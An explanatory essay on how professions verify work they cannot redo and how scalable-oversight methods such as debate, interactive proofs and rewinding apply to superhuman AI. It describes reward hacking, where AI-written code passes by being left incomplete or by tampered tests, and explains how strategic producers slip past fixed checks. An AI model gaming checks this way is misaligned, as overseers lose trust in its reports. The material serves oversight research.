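# How professions verify work they cannot reproduce, and what carries over to superhuman AI

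## Checking work that the checker could not have produced

The simplest way to verify that a piece of work is right is to redo it and compare the two answers. Professionals often cannot do that. Auditors sign off accounts they did not keep, regulators approve medical devices they did not develop, and mathematicians accept theorems they could not have proved. People who supervise AI systems face the same difficulty wherever those systems outperform them.

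When a radiologist in Germany's breast screening programme reports a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, as normal, software may show her an alert outlining a region it has scored as highly suspicious. She then has to accept or reject the suggestion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist had read with this software. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists rejected it 1,156 times and accepted it 1,077 times, and the acceptances led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 diagnoses of cancer.

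Looking more closely at the region an AI has outlined may not show whether the AI is right. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) examined earlier mammograms of Norwegian women whose cancers were later found by screening. They selected women whose two previous mammograms had both received a risk score in the top tenth from at least one of two AI models. On the images taken four years before diagnosis, one model marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of 43 cases and the other in 27 of 47. Two breast radiologists then reviewed the images, knowing where the cancer would appear. In 89% of the correctly marked images, they saw either nothing at the site or only non-specific signs that would probably not have led to a recall.

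Those figures make the software look better than it is, because every woman in the sample went on to have cancer. The full data included 281 women with a cancer and two earlier mammograms, and each model both gave the high scores and marked the correct place four years ahead for only 9 or 10% of them. About 93% of all mammograms that score in the top tenth do not show cancer. So when the software marks tissue that looks normal to a radiologist, there may be an early tumour or, far more often, nothing there, and she may not be able to tell which from the image.

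In this example, the software is the producer, and the radiologist, who accepts or rejects its work, is the checker. Recomputation means checking a result by doing all the work again. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts wrong work, in this case a mark on healthy tissue. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of both producer and checker. A biopsy can supply it when the radiologist accepts an alert, but when she rejects one, it may arrive years later or never. Eisemann and colleagues name this gap as a weakness of studies that rerun AI on old images, because nobody followed up the women whom only the AI would have flagged.

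### Two reasons for not redoing the work

One reason is the volume of work. A company may record a million transactions in a year. An auditor could check any one of them by finding the invoice and the bank entry, but she doesn't have time to check them all.

The other is ability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). No human has read it through, as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*. Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

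If the checker is able to redo the work but lacks the resources to redo all of it, she can redo a few items chosen at random and learn something about the rest. Sampling does not help if she lacks the ability, because she cannot judge the sampled items either. Many cases involve both obstacles. The Riemann proof, for example, is hard to follow partly because it is so long.

AI researchers call their version of the problem scalable oversight, the search for ways that people or weaker systems can supervise AI systems more able than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two earlier definitions that differ in much the same way. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with how to use limited amounts of human oversight effectively. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on the gap in ability, and wrote of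 supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to become a problem for human reviewers before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and that volume could overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand. This seems plausible for software, but the Riemann proof, released a month after their paper, suggests that in mathematics both problems can arrive together.

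### What a checker can examine instead

A checker who cannot redo the work can still look at five things: the product, the process that made it, the producer's record and incentives, the agreement of other independent checkers, and later outcomes. The radiologist has some access to all of them. She can study the outlined region again, and she can ask how the developers trained and tested the software and whether the vendor's sales depend on the answer. Her own experience with the software gives her a rough record of its performance. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a survey in which 12 of 21 readers thought the AI they had worked with flagged too many calcifications (small deposits of calcium). She can also consult a colleague, or recall the woman and wait for the biopsy.

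Mathematicians mainly check the proof itself, and a reader who follows every step doesn't need to trust its author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, in which mathematicians set out the values of their field, says that proofs provide the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. Computer checking can provide the certainty without the understanding. It also lets mathematicians look for agreement between checkers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several checking programs, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof within a day.

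Auditors rely on the process and on a sample of the product. They check, for instance, whether the same employee approves and makes a payment, and they trace selected entries back to documents from outside the company. The company under audit usually pays the auditor, which creates an awkward incentive.

Radiologists check their work using the product itself, independent agreement and later outcomes. Martiniussen and colleagues describe the Norwegian screening programme, in which two radiologists separately score each examination from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends it to a joint meeting. Radiologists also learn of many misses through interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which come to light before the next round. Screening finds 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and interval cancers add another 1.8.

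Regulators mostly examine the process and the outcomes that producers report. US bank supervisors, for example, expect a bank to document its quantitative models and to log the problems that arise in use. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision of the supervisors' guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Other checkers also rely on regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared one of the two AI models in the Norwegian study, so a radiologist who uses it relies on the agency's judgement as well as her own.

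### When relying on an expert is rational

A checker who cannot assess the product for herself ends up believing a result without having the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is often the rational thing to do, although one philosophical tradition, which takes its motto from Kant's advice to think for oneself, treats it as a lapse.

Suppose that A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has done the inquiry needed to get such evidence. Hardwig argued that B then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if he could not understand A's evidence. B's reasons are odd because they add nothing to the evidence for the claim and establish only that A knows what she is talking about. Hardwig's main defence is that a complex culture holds far more relevant knowledge than one person can verify, so if second-hand belief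 were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

Experts also depend on other people's work. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, and one of the groups that analysed the pictures spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained.

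A layman, B, can ask another expert, C, about A. In Hardwig's account this only lengthens the chain, because B now relies on C's judgement that A has done the inquiry, and the chain must still end with someone who has the evidence. That condition is easy to overlook when every link is a person. The chain for the Riemann proof ends with a program that has checked each step, and the chain for the mark on the mammogram ends with a risk score. Two radiologists looking back at the image with hindsight could mostly find nothing specific in it to explain the score. Hardwig's argument concerns people, so it does not settle whether a program or a score can replace his informed expert. That depends on what the checker knows about the program.

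Hardwig also granted that a layman is in trouble when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up that case and asked how a novice who remains a novice could justifiably trust one expert over a rival. One could try to judge the issue or try to judge the experts, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* puts the choice, and Goldman took the second course. He listed five kinds of evidence:

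- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals of the experts by other experts, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

The list overlaps heavily with what professional checkers examine, but it has no separate item for the process. Hardwig's reasons are largely about process, since they concern whether A did the inquiry.

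A producer can fake each kind of evidence, or a whole group of mistaken experts can share it. A novice judging an argument between experts often cannot tell whether their premises are true, but she can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. He puts less trust in quick and smooth replies, because coaching can produce them. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts. Credentials show that a candidate satisfied the certifiers, so they carry over any mistakes the certifiers make.

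To illustrate how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice would be foolish to ignore this gap, though it does not prove that the company-sponsored studies were wrong, since companies may sponsor studies of the drugs that look most promising. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to deal with, because the novice has no unbiased experts to compare with the biased ones.

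Agreement looks like the most solid evidence of the five, and Goldman shows with some simple mathematics why it may be worth nothing. Let H be the disputed claim and let X be an expert who believes it. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, X's belief should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

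When a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence about H. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

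An example with invented numbers shows how much Y's independence from X matters. Suppose H starts at even odds, and X is four times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false. X's belief in H then raises its probability to 80%. If Y also believes H, and is equally reliable and fully independent of X, the probability rises to 94%. If Y only copies X, it stays at 80%. If Y agrees with X in 90% of the cases where X is right and in 60% of those where X is wrong, it rises to about 86%.

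Correlated errors are mistakes that several checkers, or a producer and a checker, tend to make together. They are hard to spot because the agreement looks like confirmation. In the Norwegian study, both AI models selected 29 of the cancers. Another 32 were selected by only one model, so each model caught cases that the other missed. The sample included only cancer patients, so it cannot show whether the models also raise false alarms about the same healthy women.

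Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, an ordinary person could not have assessed the statement that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check it. A forecaster who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, particularly when there are too many possible answers for lucky guesses, and a novice can recognise this without becoming an astronomer. But a juror cannot look up the records of the witnesses in front of her. A record also covers only questions whose answers eventually became known, and those may be easier than the one at hand.

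### Honest error and strategic error

Faking can change how well a check works even when the check itself stays the same, so it deserves separate treatment from the other hazards discussed so far.

Suppose an auditor examines every payment above $10,000. Careless clerks make mistakes in both large and small payments, so she finds a fair share of the mistakes, and over the years she can estimate how large that share is. An employee who knows the rule and wants to steal will make payments of $9,900. The auditor will catch none of them, and she could not have predicted this from her success at catching careless mistakes. If she instead chose payments at random after they were made, the employee could no longer avoid her checks by keeping payments small.

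Wrong work can get past a check even when the producer is not dishonest in any human sense, as long as attempts that fail are thrown away and attempts that pass are kept. If a check wrongly accepts one bad piece of work in a hundred, and a producer submits 300 bad attempts whose chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 95%. Training an AI system on a reward for passing the check applies the same kind of selection many times over.

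Bodkin and colleagues distinguish accidental flaws in AI-written research code, such as a misunderstood requirement, from flaws caused by reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system gets a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by leaving the implementation incomplete or tampering with tests it would otherwise fail. A reviewer who runs the tests has a reasonable chance of catching a misunderstood requirement, but much less chance of catching flaws in code whose author, human or machine, has altered the tests.

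Hardwig saw that bad faith is a bigger problem for laymen than for peers. Fellow experts can test a biased colleague's arguments on their merits, while laymen have to take them on trust. A strategic producer can also make the evidence Goldman valued most misleading, by being accurate where the outcome will become known and careless or deceptive elsewhere. Checking with a proof assistant is less vulnerable to bad faith, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's motives. That protection covers only the exact statement the program checked, so people still have to make sure it is the statement they meant.

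## Theory: when checking an answer costs less than finding it

A person with a calculator could test whether 1,000,036,000,099 is prime by dividing it by one prime after another. None of the 78,498 primes below a million divides it, so she would probably give up long before she found a factor. But if someone tells her that it is 1,000,003 times 1,000,033, she can confirm with a single multiplication that it is not prime. She doesn't need to know how he found the factors or whether he is usually honest.

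The factors are a certificate, extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Cook's *Automation and Validation* mentions certificates for optimisation problems, equations and prime numbers. Formal proofs are certificates for theorems. Often a certificate can prove only one answer to a yes-or-no question. Two factors show that a number is not prime, but if a producer supplies none, the number may be prime or he may not have looked hard enough. To show that it is prime, he needs a different kind of certificate, and for some claims nobody knows a short certificate.

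### Freivalds' test

A checker can sometimes use random tests to check an answer without a certificate. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers.

Suppose a producer says that C is the product of A and B, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. To recompute C by the schoolbook method, the checker has to work out a million entries with 1,000 multiplications each, a billion in all. Freivalds' test is much shorter:

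1. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down a list r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies B by r, which gives another list of 1,000 numbers, and multiplies A by that list.
3. She multiplies C by r and compares the two results. If they differ, C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so one round takes 3 million and 20 rounds take 60 million. A correct C always passes. A wrong C has at most a one-in-two chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing all 20 is less than one in a million.

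A small case shows where the half comes from. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible lists. With (0, 0) or (1, 0), the checker multiplies the wrong entry by zero and misses the error. With (0, 1) or (1, 1), one of her totals is too high and she catches it. In a larger matrix, several errors in a row may cancel out, but they no longer cancel if she changes the coin toss for one of the columns containing them. Each list that misses the errors can therefore be paired with a different list that catches them, so at least half of the lists catch them.

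This works equally well against careless and dishonest producers, provided the checker tosses the coins after the producer has committed to C. A producer who knew the lists in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes, like the employee who kept his payments just under the auditor's threshold. More rounds protect against repeated attempts. A producer who submitted a million wrong matrices might have a 60% chance of getting one through 20 rounds, but less than a one-in-a-million chance with 40.

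### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test requires only the producer's answer, but in an interactive proof the checker also questions the producer. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, calling the producer the prover and the checker the verifier. László Babai introduced it separately the same year.

A colour-blind checker has two pens that look identical to her. The producer says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks him whether she did. He can tell every time if the pens differ in colour, but if they are identical he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. After 20 correct answers she has good reason to believe him, although she still can't see the difference.

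An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest producer with a true claim will always or nearly always convince the checker. Soundness means that no producer, however clever, has more than a small probability of convincing her of a false claim. Both depend on her following the procedure, and soundness here also requires that the producer can't predict her coin flips, because one who could would pass the test with two identical pens.

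The best-known theorem in this field, IP = PSPACE, shows how much a checker can verify through such questioning. IP is the class of problems whose answers a producer can prove to an efficient checker in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if it takes an astronomically long time. Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. Working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, if both sides play perfectly, is in PSPACE. A powerful enough producer could therefore convince a checker of the answer, even though a full analysis would cover more positions than anyone could read.

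The proof turns logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also work for numbers other than 0 and 1, so the checker can test the producer's claims at many more points. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the producer supplies a false polynomial and the checker compares it with the true one at a point chosen at random from a billion, her chance of missing the difference is at most 1 in 10 million. In the hard cases she cannot calculate the true polynomial herself, so she follows each answer with a question about a simpler polynomial, until she reaches one she can calculate.

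Shamir's theorem allows the producer unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Later researchers designed "doubly efficient" proofs, which require a realistic amount of work from the producer and far less from the checker.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting two producers against each other. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who is the checker here, then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

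One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to break her figure down, so she says 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. Bob knows that the 11 should be 10 and challenges it. Alice splits that range again, into 6 primes between 50 and 75 and 5 between 75 and 100, and Bob challenges the 5. A few rounds later she has to defend the claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below 2^64, a 20-digit number, would take about 64 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

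Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debate allows an efficient judge to settle any problem in PSPACE. They also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One agent names the first faulty lemma, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to see whether its conclusion follows from its premises even if she doesn't know what the technical words mean.

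*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later showed that the agent arguing for the correct answer can win without unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one agent writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much of such a debate the judge has to read. For a computation of s elementary logical operations, the judge needs about log₂ s bits to find the disputed operation and three more to check it, or about 33 bits for a billion operations.

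The judge can read so little only because someone shows her where to look. The method assumes, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not assume that either agent was honest by nature, and the two may even give the same answer. The hope is that agents trained to win will learn to tell the truth because true answers are easier to defend. Researchers have since tested parts of this hope in experiments.

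Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on one debater being truthful, or on the two being equally capable. Correlated errors are another risk. If two copies of one model overlook the same flaw, the judge will not hear it disputed.

### When the honest side cannot find the mistake

A truthful debater may know that her opponent is wrong but be unable to show where. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate with people arguing about physics questions, and in *Debate update* (2020) they called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

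They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knew at the time. The honest debater says it has smaller factors and cites a test that can show this without finding them. Her opponent says it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. She knows at least one of his two statements is false, but she can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. He can keep splitting the ranges into smaller ones for as long as she likes. Almost every small range really is free of factors, so nearly any step the judge inspects will be correct.

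Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find the flaw therefore means little. They worried more about the physics arguments. A dishonest debater could choose a plausible sub-claim that had about an even chance of being true even if his answer was wrong. He would argue for it, then build more sub-claims on it in the same way. He would end up with a large tree of true statements containing a few false ones, without knowing which were false. His opponent could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic could also say about a sound argument.

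They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the conclusion is wrong. The argument must either be small enough to search or be robust, meaning that its conclusion could be wrong only if it had many flaws.

Efficient debate still has this problem, because it requires steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that reaches its answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow it. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 steps, and each needs 1,000 simpler ones to justify it. Writing out all the simpler steps would take a million. Letting the opponent choose one original step to expand cuts the total to 2,000, but the opponent has no way to choose if a single step is wrong and neither debater knows which.

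The same post suggests that the opponent could test whether the first debater can solve problems of that kind at all by posing related sub-problems. The opponent would build these around a solution that only it knows. This works for only some families of problems.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job instead. One agent breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability, which lets it express doubt without knowing exactly where the flaw is. The first agent then has to challenge an estimate. But the protocol requires the overall answer to be stable under small changes in the probabilities, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Long chains of reasoning often lack that stability. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.9% chance of being right,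 the whole chain has about a 37% chance of being right. At 99.99% per step, that rises to about 90%.

### Human judgement as a black box

Shamir's theorem needs only one producer, and it protects the checker even if that producer lies. The reason to use two debaters instead is that the theorem covers only computations that the checker can write down as formulas. Reviewing a contract calls for human judgement at many points, and nobody has a formula for that. Computer scientists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings the proof system cannot use. A database or the web can also serve as an oracle.

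The classical proof then fails at the step that turns logic into algebra. A lawyer can say whether a clause is enforceable, and a computer stores that clause as a string of zeros and ones. But the proof would need her verdict on a string that contains a number like 17, and such a string doesn't represent a clause.

A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold no matter which oracle the parties use. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, but the debate theorem does, because the judge only has to make ordinary queries to the oracle. Chen and colleagues note that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, regards relativization as essential for any interactive proof meant to help with AI safety.

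No single-producer system lets a checker verify every task of this kind with little effort. Suppose an AI reviews a contract with 10,000 clauses and reports that all are acceptable, but it has misjudged only one. A checker who asks a lawyer about 100 clauses chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved a general version of this limit, which holds even if the checker can question the producer at length.

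### Rewinding the producer

Chen and colleagues avoided the limit by restricting the tasks. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A wrong output then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be wrong, so a few spot checks will probably find a wrong answer. They consider this a natural condition when the oracle is a person, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right would not mean much. They also suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

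That helps with occasional human slips, but it would not fix the contract review. If five lawyers assessed each clause, they would give 50,000 answers, and an AI could still hide the bad clause by misreporting three of them.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made checks on robust computations cheaper by using something a checker can do to a program but not to a person. She can save the program's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The program then has no memory of the first question. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

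1. The producer runs the computation and fixes a record of it, including every answer it says the oracle gave. It encodes the record so that any two different records differ in many places.
2. The checker looks at a few places in the encoded record to test whether those answers really lead to the claimed output. The answers are now ordinary data, so classical methods work for this part.
3. She picks some of the oracle questions at random, puts them to the real oracle and compares the answers with the record.

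The record is too long for her to read, so she asks the producer for the pieces she needs. Before each request, she resets the producer to its state just after it committed to the record. Otherwise a cheating producer could see which pieces she wanted and make up a record to fit her requests, as suspects can adjust their stories if they hear each other's interviews. Barnes and Christiano had proposed a similar method for debates, in which an opponent could question a saved copy of a debater about what it had meant.

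The number of oracle questions is proportional to 1/ε and does not grow with the size of the computation. If ε is 0.31, a wrong output means that more than 31% of the recorded answers are wrong, and the chance that 77 random questions miss all of them is less than one in two trillion. The protocol also uses no cryptography, which usually depends on unproved assumptions about how hard certain problems are. Guan and colleagues regard this as an advantage now that AI is bringing such assumptions under closer scrutiny. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI argued in a preprint that one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false.

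Guan and colleagues measured how much work checking takes, using images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. They modelled it on the judge in an experiment by Irving and colleagues. The computation runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reports whether most of the predictions agree with a proposed digit. They tested this on 50 images and increased the number of views from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million, leaving out a few images that did not have enough distinct views at the largest sizes. The checker queried the classifier a median of about 76 times at every size.

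The running times were less impressive. The checker was faster than redoing the whole computation only above about 7 million views, and at the largest sizes the producer took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. These timings used stored answers, so the checker would compare more favorably if each question took a lot of computation to answer.

The task was also easy. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was not close, and they acknowledge that the checker could have estimated a simple majority without any producer by looking at about as many random views herself. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how much work checking takes, but the checker never needed the protocol. She would need it only if the computation processed the answers further or used earlier answers to choose later questions.

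Even a perfect run establishes only what the oracle's answers imply. If the classifier labels most six-pixel views of a 4 as a 9, the checker will correctly accept that the vote goes to 9, even though the digit is a 4. If human judges were the oracle, the checker would likewise accept a mistake that most of them made. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such mistakes as a weakness of debate too.

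### Long tasks and fallible checkers

Some AI systems work for long periods and consult outside sources, or oracles, as they go. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) presents proofs for such work that the producer can update after each step without keeping the whole history. For robust computations, the checker holds a secret key that conceals which oracle answers she will check. Goldwasser and Kalai also proved that a public check with no randomness cannot, in general, have both short published parameters and few oracle questions.

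The other method has the source sign each answer digitally, which removes the need for the robustness condition. The producer cannot forge a signature, so it cannot change any answer, and anyone can check the proof without going back to the source. Auditors get some of the same protection when they ask a bank to confirm a balance directly. But a signature only shows where an answer came from, so a bank can still sign a wrong balance.

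All these theorems assume that the checker does her part correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead treats a conversation between a person and a single language model as an interactive proof in which the person may make mistakes when checking and even an honest model may answer inadequately. The person questions the model about one fixed claim. Each check the claim passes adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once there is enough. She rejects it if it fails a check or she runs out of rounds. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence.

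In one of their examples, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. She picks requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability, and checks each one. If the schedule breaks 40 of 200 requirements, 14 accurate checks will catch it more than 95% of the time. If it breaks only one, she might as well check all 200. More checks also give a good schedule more chances to be wrongly rejected. If the model or the organiser makes a mistake in 2% of checks, 14 checks will reject about a quarter of good schedules.

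Small checks can still be better than one large one, because people find them easier to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues worked through a matrix example using assumed figures for mental effort. Five rounds of a test like Freivalds' met the targets for both kinds of error, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not. They also ran simulations with a second language model as the checker. Answers that it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't estimate the human error rates that the theory needs.

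### Which professional work meets the conditions

The guarantee from rewinding holds only if the claim is exact, the computation is robust and the producer has no outside memory. Little professional work meets all three conditions, though some meets one or two.

A precisely stated claim can still be the wrong one to prove. Cook describes collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that objects flew at exactly constant velocity and at the same altitude. Someone checking the proof could be certain it was valid and still not know whether the software was safe in real traffic.

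The robustness condition does not apply to a fully formal proof, because such a proof involves no oracle. Classical methods can check it even though one false step would ruin it. But a reader of an ordinary written proof has to judge whether each step follows. One bad step can change the verdict, and a reader who checks only a sample of the steps will probably miss it.

Auditors come closer to robustness because they ask whether the total error in a set of accounts is below a tolerable amount, and a few small mistakes rarely change the answer. An error in a single very large entry can change it, so they have to give large amounts extra attention. However, auditors cannot question a finance director again as if for the first time, because she will remember their earlier questions. An AI system that keeps notes in a file or sends messages to other systems causes the same problem unless the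 checker can restore the file and the other systems to their earlier state along with the AI.

A radiologist reading one mammogram has neither a robust computation nor an oracle she can consult on the spot, because one small tumour can change the answer and the true diagnosis may not be known for years. A regulator can test a more suitable claim about the same software, such as that it detects at least 85% of the cancers in a fixed set of 10,000 images with known diagnoses. That claim is exact, and it is robust if the true figure is well away from 85%. The regulator can run a frozen copy of the software as often as she likes. But as with the digits, she may not need an interactive proof, because she could run the software on a random sample of the cancers and count how many it finds.

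## Theory: what a sample of checked items can show

Random sampling suits a checker who can judge any item but doesn't have time to judge them all. Auditors were slow to adopt it. According to a British textbook of 1881, a thorough audit should cover all of a company's transactions, and the same advice was still in the tenth edition in 1910. Auditors were probably less thorough in practice. American auditors were moving from detailed checking to tests around 1900, but in Britain the routine of ticking off vouchers and re-adding columns remained typical until the 1960s. Auditors there turned to sampling as companies grew.

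The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the US. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, allows auditors to accept some uncertainty because examining everything takes time and money, which they have to weigh against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. They therefore offer "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A material misstatement is an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

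### The audit risk model

An auditor plans her work around the risk that she will pass accounts containing a material misstatement. The audit risk model splits this risk into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. If an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If she thinks the controls are useless, control risk is 1 and the limit falls to 6.25%, so she has to test more.

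The 5% is the chance that a company's accounts are materially wrong and the auditor misses it. The chance that accounts she has passed are wrong is higher. Among 1,000 companies with these figures, 400 have a material misstatement that gets past the controls, and the auditor misses 50 of those. If she also passes all 600 sound sets of accounts, 50 of the 650 she passes are wrong, which is 7.7%.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure takes the earlier ones into account. A finance director who can override the controls can probably forge invoices too, so the misstatements that reach the auditor may be the ones she is worst at catching. If the controls never stop him and her tests miss four in five of his forgeries, the true audit risk is 0.8 × 1 × 0.8, or 64%. The PCAOB says the model is not a complete formula, though some auditors find it useful for planning.

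Audit firms don't always combine evidence in the way the model implies. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed the methods of seven large firms in 2023. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* gives an example in which a team needs 90% confidence, gets 60% from testing controls and takes the other 30% from a sample. If the two sources detected misstatements independently, a misstatement would have a 28% chance (0.4 × 0.7) of getting past both, not 10%. To reach 90%, the team would need 75% confidence from its sample, which would require nearly four times as many items.

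### How many items to check

Suppose that a proportion p of a company's payments are wrong. A payment chosen at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such payments are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that probability can be no more than 0.05, so the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment, an auditor needs to check 299 randomly chosen payments if 1% are wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answer. Auditors call this method discovery sampling. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is very small, so a sample of 299 works about as well for a million payments as for 100,000.

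If 1% or more of the payments were wrong, an auditor who checked a sample of 299 would probably find at least one error. But even if the sample is clean, nearly 10,000 payments in a population of a million could still be wrong.

The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable failure rate of 5%. If an auditor finds no failures of a control in 60 items, she may conclude that the true rate is acceptably low. If she finds two, her best estimate is 3.3%, which is still below 5%, but the PCAOB says she may find the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% too high. This is because, at a true rate of 5%, the binomial formula gives only about a 5% chance of no failures in 60 items, but about a 42% chance of two or fewer.

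### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Discovery sampling gives a $50 invoice the same chance of selection as a $500,000 one. Monetary-unit sampling corrects this by treating each dollar as an item. The auditor picks dollars and then examines the whole invoice that contains each one.

If a company's customers owe it $50 million and the auditor can tolerate an error of $1 million, the tolerable error is 2% of the dollars. Three divided by 0.02 is 150, so she needs to sample 150 individual dollars. She picks a random starting point within the first $333,333 and then takes every 333,333rd dollar. The sample is certain to include any invoice for $333,333 or more, and it has a 1% chance of including an invoice for $3,333.

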